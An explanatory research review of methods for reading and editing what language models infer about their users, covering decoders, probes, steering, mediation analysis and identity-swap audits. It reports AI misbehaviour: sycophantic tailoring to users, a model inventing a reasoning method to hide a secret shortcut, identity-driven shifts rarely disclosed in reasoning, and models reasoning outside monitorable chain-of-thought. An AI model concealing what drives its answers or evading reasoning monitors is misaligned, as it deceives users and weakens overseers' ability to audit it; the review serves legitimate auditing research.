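One version of the decoder takes activations from a single middle layer of Llama and inserts them at the bottom of the decoder. Another takes activations from every layer and inserts them at its matching layers. To test whether a decoder could read attributes it wasn't trained on, the researchers left six attributes, including gender, age group and religious affiliation, out of the training data for some decoders.

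### What the decoder found in real conversations

The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants also completed a survey about themselves. On Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder identified the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time, while asking Llama directly gave the right answer 56 per cent of the time. But the decoder matched Llama's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, so it was better at reading the model's belief than at identifying the user's gender.

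If both percentages cover the same conversations, they also give a minimum for how often Llama was wrong. The decoder's answer differed from the user's true gender in 39 per cent of conversations and from Llama's belief in 27 per cent. In at least 12 per cent, then, the decoder matched Llama's belief and that belief was wrong. In those conversations, a reader trained on the true gender would mislead an auditor about Llama's belief.

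A decoder whose training included gender also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on PRISM users' true genders. This result shows that the usual labels, which record users' true attributes, are a poor substitute for labels of what the model believes. It isn't a fair comparison of decoders and probes, because only the decoder was trained to predict beliefs. The decoder also received the user's whole latest message, while the probe received only the last five tokens before the reply.

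These figures are modest for an attribute with two common values. The researchers found two follow-ups that worked for gender on the 8-billion-parameter model, a Wikipedia-style summary box about the user and an obituary, and used only conversations in which both gave the same gender. For every other attribute, and for the 70-billion-parameter model, all the follow-ups they tried were heavily biased. The evidence that this decoder can read the model's beliefs in real conversations, rather than facts about users, is therefore limited to gender in the 8-billion-parameter model.

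On the larger model, Choi and colleagues could compare readings only with the survey. The decoder got gender right 47 per cent of the time. Asking the model an open question gave the right answer 26 per cent of the time, and asking a multiple-choice question 6 per cent. The last figure is far below chance, which suggests that the model was avoiding the answer rather than guessing badly. Choi and colleagues suspect that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The decoder's own score is poor, but the gap between it and the model's answers is a good reason not to rely on what a model says about its user.

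A decoder can also be right without reading a belief. Activations preserve much of what the user wrote, so the decoder could reconstruct the user's words and make its own guess from them. Because it is a copy of the model, it would tend to make the same mistakes as the original. A high rate of agreement with the revealed belief can't rule this out, just as a probe's accuracy means little without the text-only floor. Changing the activations while keeping the user's words fixed helps distinguish reading a belief from guessing again from the text.

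### Reading a belief without controlling it

In the first such test, the researchers used the decoder to choose how to change the activations. Suppose Llama treats a user as Swiss and the researchers want it to treat the user as Lebanese. They write ten questions and answers that fit Lebanon, such as "What country does the assistant think the user lives in?" and "Lebanon". They then adjust the recorded activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give those answers. They put the altered activations back into Llama and measure its revealed belief again.

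With the all-layer decoder, the reading switched almost immediately and Llama's answers followed more gradually. The two stayed close for gender but less so for country, occupation and religion. The researchers scored gender from the probability of a single word and the other attributes from free writing, which is a noisier measure. With the one-layer decoder, the reading changed just as readily, but Llama's answers changed much less.

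Reading accuracy didn't predict that failure, since the two decoders were about equally accurate. The small steps had apparently changed the decoder's output without changing the assumption behind Llama's replies. Earlier layers may have already passed the original country on to later tokens, so a change at one middle layer came too late to remove it. A decoder trained on Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's more general data similarly read one of the synthetic test sets almost perfectly but was much worse at controlling the model. An auditor therefore can't infer from a decoder's accuracy that it has found the part of the activations that drives the reply.

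In a further test, the researchers chose what to change in Llama without using the decoder. They used circuit tracing, a method for finding the parts of a model that produce a particular output, to identify 14 neurons linked to France, 26 linked to India and 8 linked to South Korea. (A neuron is a single number computed within a layer.) They then turned these neurons up while Llama read the user's message. In one example, the user mentions eating a bowl of kimchi stew every day, and Llama has to fill in the user's country. As the researchers turned up the France neurons, France became more probable in Llama's answers, and the decoder's reading followed fairly closely. The decoder's training hadn't included edits of this kind.

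This result is the best evidence that the decoder reads the model's state instead of guessing from the words, since the words still pointed to Korea. The one-layer decoder did as well here as the all-layer one, so it also picks up a real signal. But the evidence covers only three countries, and country is a more concrete attribute than deference.

### Compressing the belief into 128 numbers

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), Munich researchers Holmov, Huang and colleagues wanted a representation of the user that they could both read and edit. They took their labels from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions such as "Which best describes this user's intent?", averaging its probabilities across different wordings and option orders. This method captures the belief that the model states, which may differ from the one its writing reveals. A model might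 pick "trusting" from a list and still write as if the user were sceptical. The Transluce result for the 70-billion-parameter model also shows that multiple-choice questions can fail badly.

In belief self-distillation, two copies of the same model play different parts, and neither copy's weights change. The *teacher* reads the conversation. The *student* gets a multiple-choice question about the user but never sees the conversation. Between them are two learned matrices, A and B:

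user vector = A × (teacher's activations at the last token)

student's new activations = student's old activations + B × (user vector)

A compresses the teacher's activations by a factor of 32, to 128 numbers, and B turns these into a change in the student's residual stream. Training adjusts A and B until the student's answers match those the model gives after reading the whole conversation. Anything the student gets right about Ana must have come through the 128 numbers.

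The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate:

KL = Σ b(value) × ln( b(value) / s(value) )

where b is the model's belief after reading the conversation and s is the student's answer. Suppose the model thinks Ana is 70 per cent likely to be trusting towards AI and 30 per cent likely to be sceptical. A student that answers 50–50 has a divergence of 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08. A student that has the two the wrong way round scores 0.34.

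Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. They used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts written to get models to misbehave. Their 13 attributes go well beyond the usual demographic ones:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Gender | male, female, non-binary |
| Continent | Europe, Asia, Africa, North America, South America, Australia |
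| Education | school, university |
| Political orientation | apolitical, centre, green, left, right |
| Income | low, middle, high |
| Trust in AI | sceptical, trusting |
| Tolerance of AI errors | low, high |
| Interaction style | transactional, conversational, hostile |
| Intent | benign, adversarial |
| Reasoning complexity | simple, moderate, sophisticated |
| Truth-seeking intent | truth-seeking, confirmation-seeking, persuasion-seeking |
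| Emotional state | neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad, excited |
| Evidence preference | anecdotal, intuitive, empirical, theoretical |

Several of these are relevant to Ana and Ben. An adviser that appeals to respected philosophers with one user and to arithmetic with another might be responding to each user's trust in AI, their emotional state or the kind of evidence they seem to prefer.

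The compression lost little information. On Llama, simple probes trained on the 128 numbers recovered the model's top answer 77 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for probes on the full activations. The model's answers varied more with the wording of the question. For a typical attribute, only 72 to 78 per cent of wordings produced the majority's top answer, depending on the model. Llama also gave no usable answer about political orientation in 14.4 per cent of conversations. These probes may therefore learn some beliefs that the model would not have stated if the question had been worded differently.

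### Edits that spill over

To edit a belief, for example from sceptical to trusting, the researchers steer the model with the difference between the average user vectors of the sceptical and trusting groups, applied through B. They then ask the multiple-choice questions again. On Llama, this changed the answer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for an edit of the same size computed from the raw activations and 13 per cent for a random one. The advantage was smaller on the other models, with 51 per cent against 38 on Qwen and 44 against 21 on OLMo. Trust in AI was among the easiest beliefs to change on all three models.

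However, on Llama each edit also changed an average of 37 per cent of the answers about the other twelve attributes. An auditor who changed the model's representation of Ana from "stressed" to "neutral" and got a different argument couldn't be sure that stress was the reason. Some of these extra changes may reflect how the model works, because it may link some attributes to each other.

Four of the directions almost coincide: sceptical to trusting, hostile to conversational, adversarial to benign, and low to high tolerance of AI errors. Their average cosine similarity is 0.91, where 1 means exactly the same direction. A reading of "sceptical" for Ben could therefore reflect an estimate that he is hostile or means harm, and an adviser might treat a hostile person differently from a careful one. The mix of training text could have strengthened this overlap, since more than half of it was prompts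 designed to cause trouble.

The steering percentages count answers to questions about the user, the kind of question the method was trained on. For open-ended writing, Holmov and colleagues show examples, such as an edit that switches the protagonist of a story. They also found that the user's inferred intent affects whether a model refuses a request.

### Stated cues and the default user

The same researchers tested whether a reader trained on explicit statements works when users don't describe themselves. They prefixed simple tasks with cues, such as "I don't really trust AI answers" before a request for ways to save energy. Linear probes trained on Llama's activations for these messages scored an F1 of 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the right answer was the model's own belief and guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations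 scored 0.70 on such conversations and 0.72 on the messages with planted cues. The results for Qwen and OLMo followed the same pattern.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that stated cues produce different representations from those that arise in ordinary conversation. A simpler explanation is that the training set had only four fixed phrasings for each value, so a probe could reach 0.99 by recognising the phrases and then fail when they were missing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used training messages that made this shortcut harder, and their probes, trained on stated gender, still worked when the cues were names and jobs. Under either explanation, a probe trained on users who say "I'm anxious" is a poor choice for Ana, who never says so.

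Natural conversations pose a different problem because most of the user vector is the same for everybody. A typical vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the average. When the researchers decoded the average, the result for all three models was a male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign user. Only "benign" was decoded with high confidence (0.98). The researchers acknowledge that this default probably reflects the people and prompts in the training conversations.

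If the reading for Ana is "European, middle income", that may be the model's default, and an auditor would learn more from how far her reading differs from the default. The Transluce filter handles this problem by comparing each belief with the one the model has without any information about the user.

The differences around the average are also similar across the three models. When two models disagreed about a user, the researchers rotated the first model's user vector into the second's space. The second model's probe then gave the first model's answer 53 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. That rate is too low for an auditor to build a reader on one model and use it unchanged on another.

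### Seeing what a reading rests on

A decoder that answers "female" doesn't show why it gave that answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025), also from Transluce, addresses this by splitting the reader into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each token's activations into a list of at most 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder receives only that list and a question. Because the encoder never receives the question, its selection of concepts can't be tailored to it.

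The encoder and decoder first learn the dictionary together from ordinary web text, with the decoder trained to predict the next words of a passage from the concepts active in the words before. A separate automated process then describes each concept from the text that activates it. Finally, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about 78 of the 80 user attributes, leaving out gender and age. With enough web text in the first stage, the decoder did about as well on those two attributes as an ordinary LatentQA decoder that reads the full activations.

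In one example, a hidden instruction describes the user as having "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asks about signs of hormonal imbalance. The automated descriptions identify two of the relevant active concepts as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These men's names are a reasonable sign that Llama was treating the user as a man, and an auditor can see them without trusting the decoder.

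Other descriptions are harder to use. When Llama refused dangerous requests, the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability about half the time, and a concept related to law was active in 48 of 50 cases. But that concept's description also covers full stops, formal contexts and references to future events, so the concept's activity only weakly supports the decoder's explanation.

The short concept list can also leave out important information. In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer to a question about prime numbers. When they asked Llama how it had found the answer, it tended to make up a clever method. The decoders were much more likely to report the shortcut, but the version that did best had no concept list and read the activations directly.

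Circuit tracing works backwards from a word in the model's output to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses this method to study Llama's beliefs about a user's gender. In each example, the user mentions a fact about themselves, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for a Wikipedia-style summary box. The researchers wrote the start of Llama's reply so that the next word had to be a gender. One neuron in layer 24 contributed more to that word in every example with a male user than in any other example.

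This gives a more specific account than a probe or decoder can, because it identifies the components that led to the word "Male". But it has to start from a word, and an adviser's choice between two arguments about future generations involves more than a single word. The researchers also call the data "relatively contrived".

Arora and colleagues also report that the token position of the model's inferences varies. This is a problem for belief self-distillation, which reads only the last token of the conversation, and for most probes. If Llama's inference about Ana is represented mainly at her apology, a method that reads only the end of her message could miss it. Transluce's decoders read every token of the message, so they should be less likely to miss it.

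### Beliefs that nobody asks about

All these readers mainly detect attributes that someone chose to look for. Holmov and colleagues point out that their choice of attributes shapes the 128 numbers, which may not contain everything the model has inferred. If the adviser has inferred that Ana is religious or recently bereaved, none of the 13 attributes would show it directly.

A decoder that answers in plain words is more flexible. An auditor could ask it, "What is the main thing that the assistant assumes about the user?", which is one of the example questions in Choi and colleagues' steering test. But their accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions about named attributes. To check an open answer such as "the user wants to be told what to think", an auditor would have to design follow-up questions for that belief, and the PRISM results show how hard it is to find questions that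 don't bias the answer.

Concept lists come closest to showing an auditor something unexpected, because the encoder produces them without needing a question. But at 16 concepts per token, a 300-token message produces up to 4,800 entries, many with vague descriptions, so in practice the auditor would need to search the lists for something specific or ask the decoder a question.

Some beliefs, such as who exactly the user is, don't fit a list of attributes. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tell models the user's identity. One prompt tells Claude Sonnet 5 that it is talking to Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a co-author of the study. According to Holmov and colleagues, who discuss this work, frontier models change their behaviour when they infer a user's identity and rarely mention it. If an adviser recognised Ana as a journalist who writes about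 AI companies, it might choose its arguments with that in mind, even while the readings for her gender, income and evidence preference looked ordinary.

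## Does the model act on what it has inferred?

An auditor may be able to read from the activations that the adviser represents Ana as deferential. This alone doesn't show whether her apparent deference changes the answer, or whether the adviser's written reasoning mentions it. The adviser might give her the same argument as everyone else. It might appeal to expert opinion because she seems deferential, but leave her out of its written reasoning. Or it might write in its reasoning that she seems nervous and needs a gentle answer, then produce its standard reply.

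The earlier steering experiments also left open whether Ana's own words would move the model far enough to change her reply.

### Following a cue through the model

*Causal mediation analysis* splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate step, the mediator, and the part that takes other routes. Here the cause is what the user writes, the mediator is the user model, and the outcome is the reply. Let Y(conversation, user model) be the probability that the reply appeals to expert opinion. Then:

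total effect = Y(Ana, Ana) − Y(Ben, Ben)

indirect effect = Y(Ben, Ana) − Y(Ben, Ben)

direct effect = Y(Ana, Ben) − Y(Ben, Ben)

Y(Ben, Ana) never occurs naturally, because it combines Ben's words with the model's representation of Ana. Researchers can produce it with *activation patching*, the same kind of overwriting used to give Transluce's decoder its input. They save the mediator's activations from Ana's conversation and hold the mediator at those values while the model processes Ben's, as *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) explains.

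Suppose the adviser appeals to experts in 60 per cent of its replies to Ana and 20 per cent of its replies to Ben. Patching Ana's user model into Ben's conversation raises his figure to 45 per cent. The total effect is 40 percentage points, and 25 of them pass through the user model. The other 15 needn't be suspicious, because Ana asked what the experts think and the adviser may just be answering her.

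In their 2025 follow-up to the dashboard work, Chen and colleagues applied this approach to several open-weight models. They first measured how a user's attributes changed the probes' readings, and deleted single words from the messages to see how far each had moved the reading. They then edited the representation and compared the replies to 120 requests. In every model they tested, the representation of the user causally affected the reply. They warn that the analysis is delicate, because the subtle cues that reveal a user's attributes are mixed with other differences between conversations.

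Measuring the two steps separately doesn't show that a real user's messages shift the representation enough to change the reply. Suppose Ana's apologies move the model's representation one unit towards "deferential", the researchers' edit moves it eight units, and the reply changes only beyond five. Both steps would show an effect, yet Ana's apologies would make no difference to her answer. The comparison with stated attributes partly addresses this problem, since a real user might state an attribute, and doing so changed replies in the same way as the edit. But it doesn't test cases like Ana's, where the user hasn't stated the attribute and the model has to infer it.

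### Do ordinary hints change the recommendations?

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le had GPT-4o write 50 sets of matched conversations for nine kinds of user: Black, Asian and White; male and female; child, adolescent, adult and older adult. In the cued version, each of the user's five messages contained one hint, such as a cultural reference, a food or a hobby. The neutral version followed the same topics but replaced the hints with filler. Neither version named the group, and both ended with a request for five films. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered.

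The researchers measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed between the two versions, and what share of the five films had a stereotyped link to the group. The hints produced a significant change in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and group. Hints of a Black user or a child changed the films on all five models, while hints of a White user changed them on none. This fits the previous section's finding that the default user was European, because if a model already treats the user as White by default, such a hint gives it little to adjust.

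To connect the films to the activations, Yan, Wu and Le subtracted one version from the other at the last token of the film request:

ΔA = A(cued conversation) − A(neutral conversation)

signal = length of ΔA / length of A(film request alone)

They averaged the signal over the layers where activation patching had shown the hints taking effect. They then checked whether a larger signal went with a larger change in the recommended films across each group's 50 conversations. The highest correlation was 0.87, for hints of an Asian user on Llama. For hints of a Black user, the correlation with the share of stereotyped films was between 0.72 and 0.85 across the five models. Correlations were generally weaker where the recommendations had changed less, and none exceeded 0.34 for hints of a White user.

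This is good evidence that the change in activations and the change in films are linked. The signal would be hard to use on a single conversation, though, because it requires a neutral version of the same conversation for comparison. An auditor with only Ana's chat would have to write a version without the apologies and hope that nothing else important had changed. The signal also measures only how far the activations moved, not which trait moved them.

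### Taking the signal out

The researchers next tried to remove the effect of a hint. They averaged ΔA over many conversations to get a direction v for each trait, scaled to length 1, and changed the activations h while the model wrote:

h′ = h − α (v · h) v

Setting α = 1 removes the component of h along v. On Qwen3-8B, editing along the race direction with α = 5 lowered the share of race-linked films by 0.128 in conversations that also hinted at age, or about two fewer such films in every three lists of five. An edit of the same size in a random direction changed the share by only 0.001. Telling the model to ignore demographics was usually less effective, and on Mistral it sometimes moved the recommendations the wrong way. Editing lowered the model's score on a standard knowledge test by at most 2.8 points.

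However, setting α = 5 reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong, because the part of h along v is multiplied by (1 − 5) = −4. The effect grew steadily as α increased, which supports a causal link, but the main reductions reported don't show how much the films would have changed if the model had merely lacked the signal.

The edits were often imprecise too. In 18 tests on three models, the targeted kind of film became significantly less common in seven, and films linked to the user's other trait stayed the same in only three of those seven. The most precise result came from Mistral, where removing gender reduced gender-linked films by 0.169 and left race-linked films almost unchanged. On Qwen3-8B, removing race reduced race-linked films by 0.130 but also reduced age-linked films by 0.104.

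Two hints together changed the films 28 to 38 per cent less than the sum of their separate effects. If the same holds for arguments, an auditor who measured the effects of Ana's anxiety and her deference separately and then added them would overestimate their combined effect.

The largest doubt is whether the signal represents the user or only the topic and tone of the conversation. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black Americans because the conversation has turned to Black culture, whoever the user is. Yan, Wu and Le acknowledge this. They trace a path from hint to activations to recommendation, but don't claim that the model first infers the user's identity. Similarly, the model may reply gently to Ana's apologetic message because it is continuing in the tone of the conversation, without inferring anything about her character.

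### Assumptions about what the user wants

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to moral advice than film lists do. It studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they would like to hear, and concentrates on the social kind, in which a model affirms what a person did or feels when they needed a frank assessment. Some of its material comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers used posts whose writers were in the wrong.

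The researchers first asked models for their three most likely descriptions of the user. For the sets of personal and moral questions, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". GPT-4o used it in 28 per cent of its answers about the Reddit posts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 27 per cent. For a sample of general chatbot conversations, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

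For the experiments, models scored each user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions. The researchers expected six of them to increase sycophancy, including that the user wants validation, wants emotional support, or is right. They expected the other three to reduce it: that the user wants information, practical help or objectivity. They then trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and steered the models along the probes' directions at different strengths. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of social sycophancy:

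- validation, or comforting the user and endorsing their perspective;
- indirectness, or hedging where a clear statement was possible;
- framing, or accepting a doubtful premise without challenging it.

Steering towards the first group of assumptions produced steadily more validation and more hedging. Steering towards "wants information" or "wants practical help" reduced validation. Steering towards "wants objectivity" unexpectedly increased hedging. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct.

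The result for framing matters most for Ana and Ben, because their replies left out serious objections, which is closer to leaving a premise unchallenged than to excessive warmth. Steering towards information or practical help consistently reduced framing sycophancy, but the overall change was small. So the experiment shows that assuming a user wants reassurance can make a model's reply warmer and vaguer. It gives weaker evidence that this assumption determines which objections the reply includes.

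The probes also may not read Llama's own assumptions. Many of the training scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini, so a probe on Llama may have learned what any careful reader would infer from the message, whether or not Llama infers it. Two results suggest that the probes do read something in Llama. Training on Llama-70B's own scores produced the best probes for both Llama models. And when the researchers added a sentence such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support", nearly all the probes gave a higher reading than when they added the same sentence with "is not seeking".

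For comparison, the researchers also steered with probes trained directly on sycophancy. The replies became less sycophantic, but their quality, as scored by a separate model, fell by more than half in the worst case. Steering with assumptions reduced quality by about 10 per cent at most. Cheng and colleagues conclude that assumptions about the user are a step on the way to sycophancy. That is plausible, but it relies on the finding that steering with assumptions did less damage to quality, and they didn't measure how much of an ordinary message's effect on the reply passes through the assumption.

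A separate experiment suggests that the assumptions are often wrong. One group of crowdworkers judged what kind of support the writer of a question wanted from other people, and another group said what they would expect if they put the same question to an AI. For the Reddit posts, 68 per cent of the first group chose comfort or reassurance, compared with 54 per cent of the second. For statements that the researchers had written to seek validation implicitly, the figures were 94 and 58 per cent. Cheng and colleagues argue that models learn from conversations between humans and don't adjust for the difference. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the first group judged somebody else's wishes and the second imagined asking. Still, Ana could easily want a frank assessment from an adviser that has mistaken her apologies for a request for comfort.

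Such assumptions can also grow stronger over a long conversation. The researchers examined eight transcripts, each with more than 500 turns, from people who had suffered severe psychological harm during delusional exchanges with chatbots. The scores that GPT-4o and Gemini gave these users for assumptions that favour sycophancy rose as the conversations went on. Llama-70B's scores fell, possibly because it handles long texts less well.

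According to the study, asking a model for its assumptions before it answers can make the answer more sycophantic. An auditor who wants to question the adviser about Ana should therefore do it in a copy of her conversation.

What a model infers about its user can affect whether it answers, as well as its tone. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* reports that models represent each of a user's knowledge, intent, emotion and beliefs along several related directions, and that a prompt's position along those directions predicts whether the model will refuse it. When Holmov and colleagues changed the inferred intent but kept the request fixed, the refusals changed, which suggests that the inference helps cause refusals rather than only predicting them. If deference also occupies several directions, an auditor who removes only one could leave most of the deference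 in place and wrongly conclude that it didn't influence the reply.

### Inferences that leave the advice alone

All the causal evidence so far comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Companies do a great deal of further training on how their commercial models treat people, and that training might stop what a model infers about a user from affecting its answers.

In August 2026 the researcher behind the emoji study looked for this. On three small open models, steering towards higher status raised recommended salaries by 141 per cent. The researcher then tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 without access to their activations, by comparing each model's description of a user with its advice.

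Two invented users chatted for several turns without stating their class, one mentioning Aspen and boarding school and the other double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked an identical question about salary. The researcher asked each model to guess the users' incomes only after it had answered. Gemini put the first user at roughly $800,000 to $1 million a year and the second at about $85,000, but its salary advice was about $147,500 for the first and $145,000 for the second. The inferred incomes differed about tenfold, while the advice differed by about 2 per cent. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT declined to give a figure but named Aspen and boarding school as clues.

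Names similarly affected fiction but not advice in these tests. In fiction, a model gave a character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. When users with those names asked for help with a budget, both got a plan for $4,000 a month. In all 40 replies to users with different names who described chest symptoms, the models advised them to take the symptoms seriously and seek an evaluation.

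The results for books and travel were different. The models recommended more romance novels when a request was chatty and included an emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. When the researcher asked, the models said that the chatty user was probably a woman. Their travel advice stressed safety and wellness for users who seemed feminine, and adventure and nightlife for those who seemed masculine, sometimes for similar destinations.

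The researcher guesses that training has taught these models to ignore an inferred identity where using it would look like discrimination, and to use it where that would look like personalisation. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A sensible adviser would behave this way without special training, because the right salary for a job depends mainly on the job, while the right novel depends on the reader. The income question also came last, so Gemini may not have estimated anyone's income before then. The test was small, and its most striking comparison involves only two users.

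It does show that a large difference in what a model can infer doesn't always lead to a large difference in what it advises. It is harder to guess whether moral advice would be equally stable. Choosing an argument because Ana is deferential doesn't involve her race, sex or class, so training against discrimination might not affect it, and it could look like ordinary tact. The travel replies are the closest parallel, because the models sometimes made similar recommendations but gave different reasons for them.

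Kantharuban and colleagues found something similar in the older models they tested. Students asked for university recommendations and raised the same concern about cost, and the researchers varied only the dialect. The models' explanations put more weight on lenient admissions for users who wrote in a Hispanic-associated dialect and on part-time work for those who wrote in a Black-associated one. An audit that counted only which universities the models recommended would have missed these differences.

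### When the model knows exactly who is asking

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, places a logged-in user's email address in the model's context. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this to run, in effect, a large user-swap test with 280 invented or real identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented colleagues at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public. Besides the address, the model received a short memory note with the person's name and their job or employer.

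The model did four tasks unrelated to the user. It chose an action in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way, estimated its chance of solving a hard exam question, graded another reply, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful. Each identity got the same items, about 100 per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the rest.

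The average shifts were small. The model's confidence in its own conduct was 1.4 percentage points lower with famous AI figures than with members of the public. Its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale. Invented colleagues of these figures produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

The shifts were much larger for a few individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for members of the public. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when they came from the linguist Emily Bender, and 13 points less likely to give her substantive help. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results are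 not evidence about the people named, and that nobody appears to have sought or designed the treatment. In another model, GLM-5.2, the largest shift was for Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Askell ranked 45th.

An audit that averages over groups could therefore report a negligible effect and miss the people for whom it is large. The findings are fairly reassuring for someone like Ana. Once the researchers allowed for random variation, the model's confidence in its own conduct differed very little from one member of the public to another. But those identities differed only in name, address and job, and they all asked in the same words, so the test couldn't detect any response to Ana's manner.

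The kind of question also seems to matter. In small pilot tests, several more objective tasks showed no effect of identity. In the grading task, three of four detailed marking schemes closed the gap between Askell and ordinary users. A question about what people owe to future generations has no marking scheme, which leaves more room for the user's identity to affect the answer.

### What models disclose

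When Kantharuban and colleagues asked models whether race had influenced their recommendations, a "yes" was more informative than a "no". When Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged the influence of race, the neighbourhoods it suggested to Black users averaged 36.5 per cent Black residents, more than twice the share when it answered no. Models also acknowledged this influence almost every time a non-White user had stated their race outright.

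In their main run, Zhong and colleagues had a second model search Claude's written reasoning for any explicit sign that it was considering who the user was. It found one in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84 per cent). Anthropic releases only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the full text may contain more such signs. But the effect doesn't depend on that text. When the researchers switched reasoning off, which left no reasoning for a monitor to read, the average shift in confidence for famous AI figures shrank only slightly, and Askell's stayed at about 5 points.

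A variation on the experiment shows that disclosure depends on how the model gets the information. The researchers gave invented users a job description that said they tested Claude for misaligned behaviour. For some of these users, Claude's reasoning mentioned who they were in 25 per cent of responses. Turning reasoning off weakened the effect of the job description much more than it had weakened the effect of a famous name. A fact spelled out in the context seems to affect responses partly through the written reasoning, where a reader can find it, while recognition of a name seems to affect them in another way. This fits Gema and colleagues' finding on inferred preferences, and Ana's deference is never spelled out either.

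Zhong and colleagues compared 24 models and found that 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, though the difference was statistically significant for only 16. Newer models mostly mentioned the user less in their reasoning. Among earlier models, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64 per cent of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash was a clear exception among recent models, at 63 per cent.

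The decline extends beyond reasoning about users. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. For example, according to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it does so without writing out any working. The previous limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although AISI gives no figures for how often this happens in normal use.

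OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links models' growing ability to reason without writing to better basic training and some changes in model design. It predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. Deciding that Ana would prefer an appeal to authority probably takes far less work than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a current model could do it without writing anything down.

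An auditor can put rough numbers on what this means for Ana. Suppose that, before looking, the auditor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the adviser tailored its argument to her deference. A probe then gives "deferential, 90%". If the model would represent her that way whether or not it used the fact, the estimate stays at 30 per cent. (A reading of "confident" would have been more useful, if the auditor trusted it, because an adviser can't exploit a trait that it hasn't represented.) Next the auditor reads the written reasoning and finds no mention of Ana. If an adviser that tailors mentions the user 1 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't tailor never does, the estimate becomes

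(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.298

or 29.8 per cent. The auditor has a reading and a full page of reasoning, and is almost exactly where they started. The estimate should move much further if someone takes "deferential" out of the activations, leaves Ana's question as she wrote it, and gets a different set of arguments.

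## Does fitting an argument to the person make it more persuasive?

An auditor may show that the adviser tailored its argument to Ana. How much this should worry Ana depends partly on whether the tailored argument was more likely to change her mind than a generic one. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people, with conflicting results. The results have conflicted less sharply since September 2026, when the group behind the best-known positive result corrected it.

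### Debates with and without personal data

That result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people in the United States debated propositions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 was instructed to use these details to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

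The researchers reported the results as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds that a participant came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data about them than when it was a person who knew nothing about them. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Human debaters were not detectably more persuasive when they had the data.

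To isolate the effect of tailoring, GPT-4 with the data has to be compared with GPT-4 without it:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

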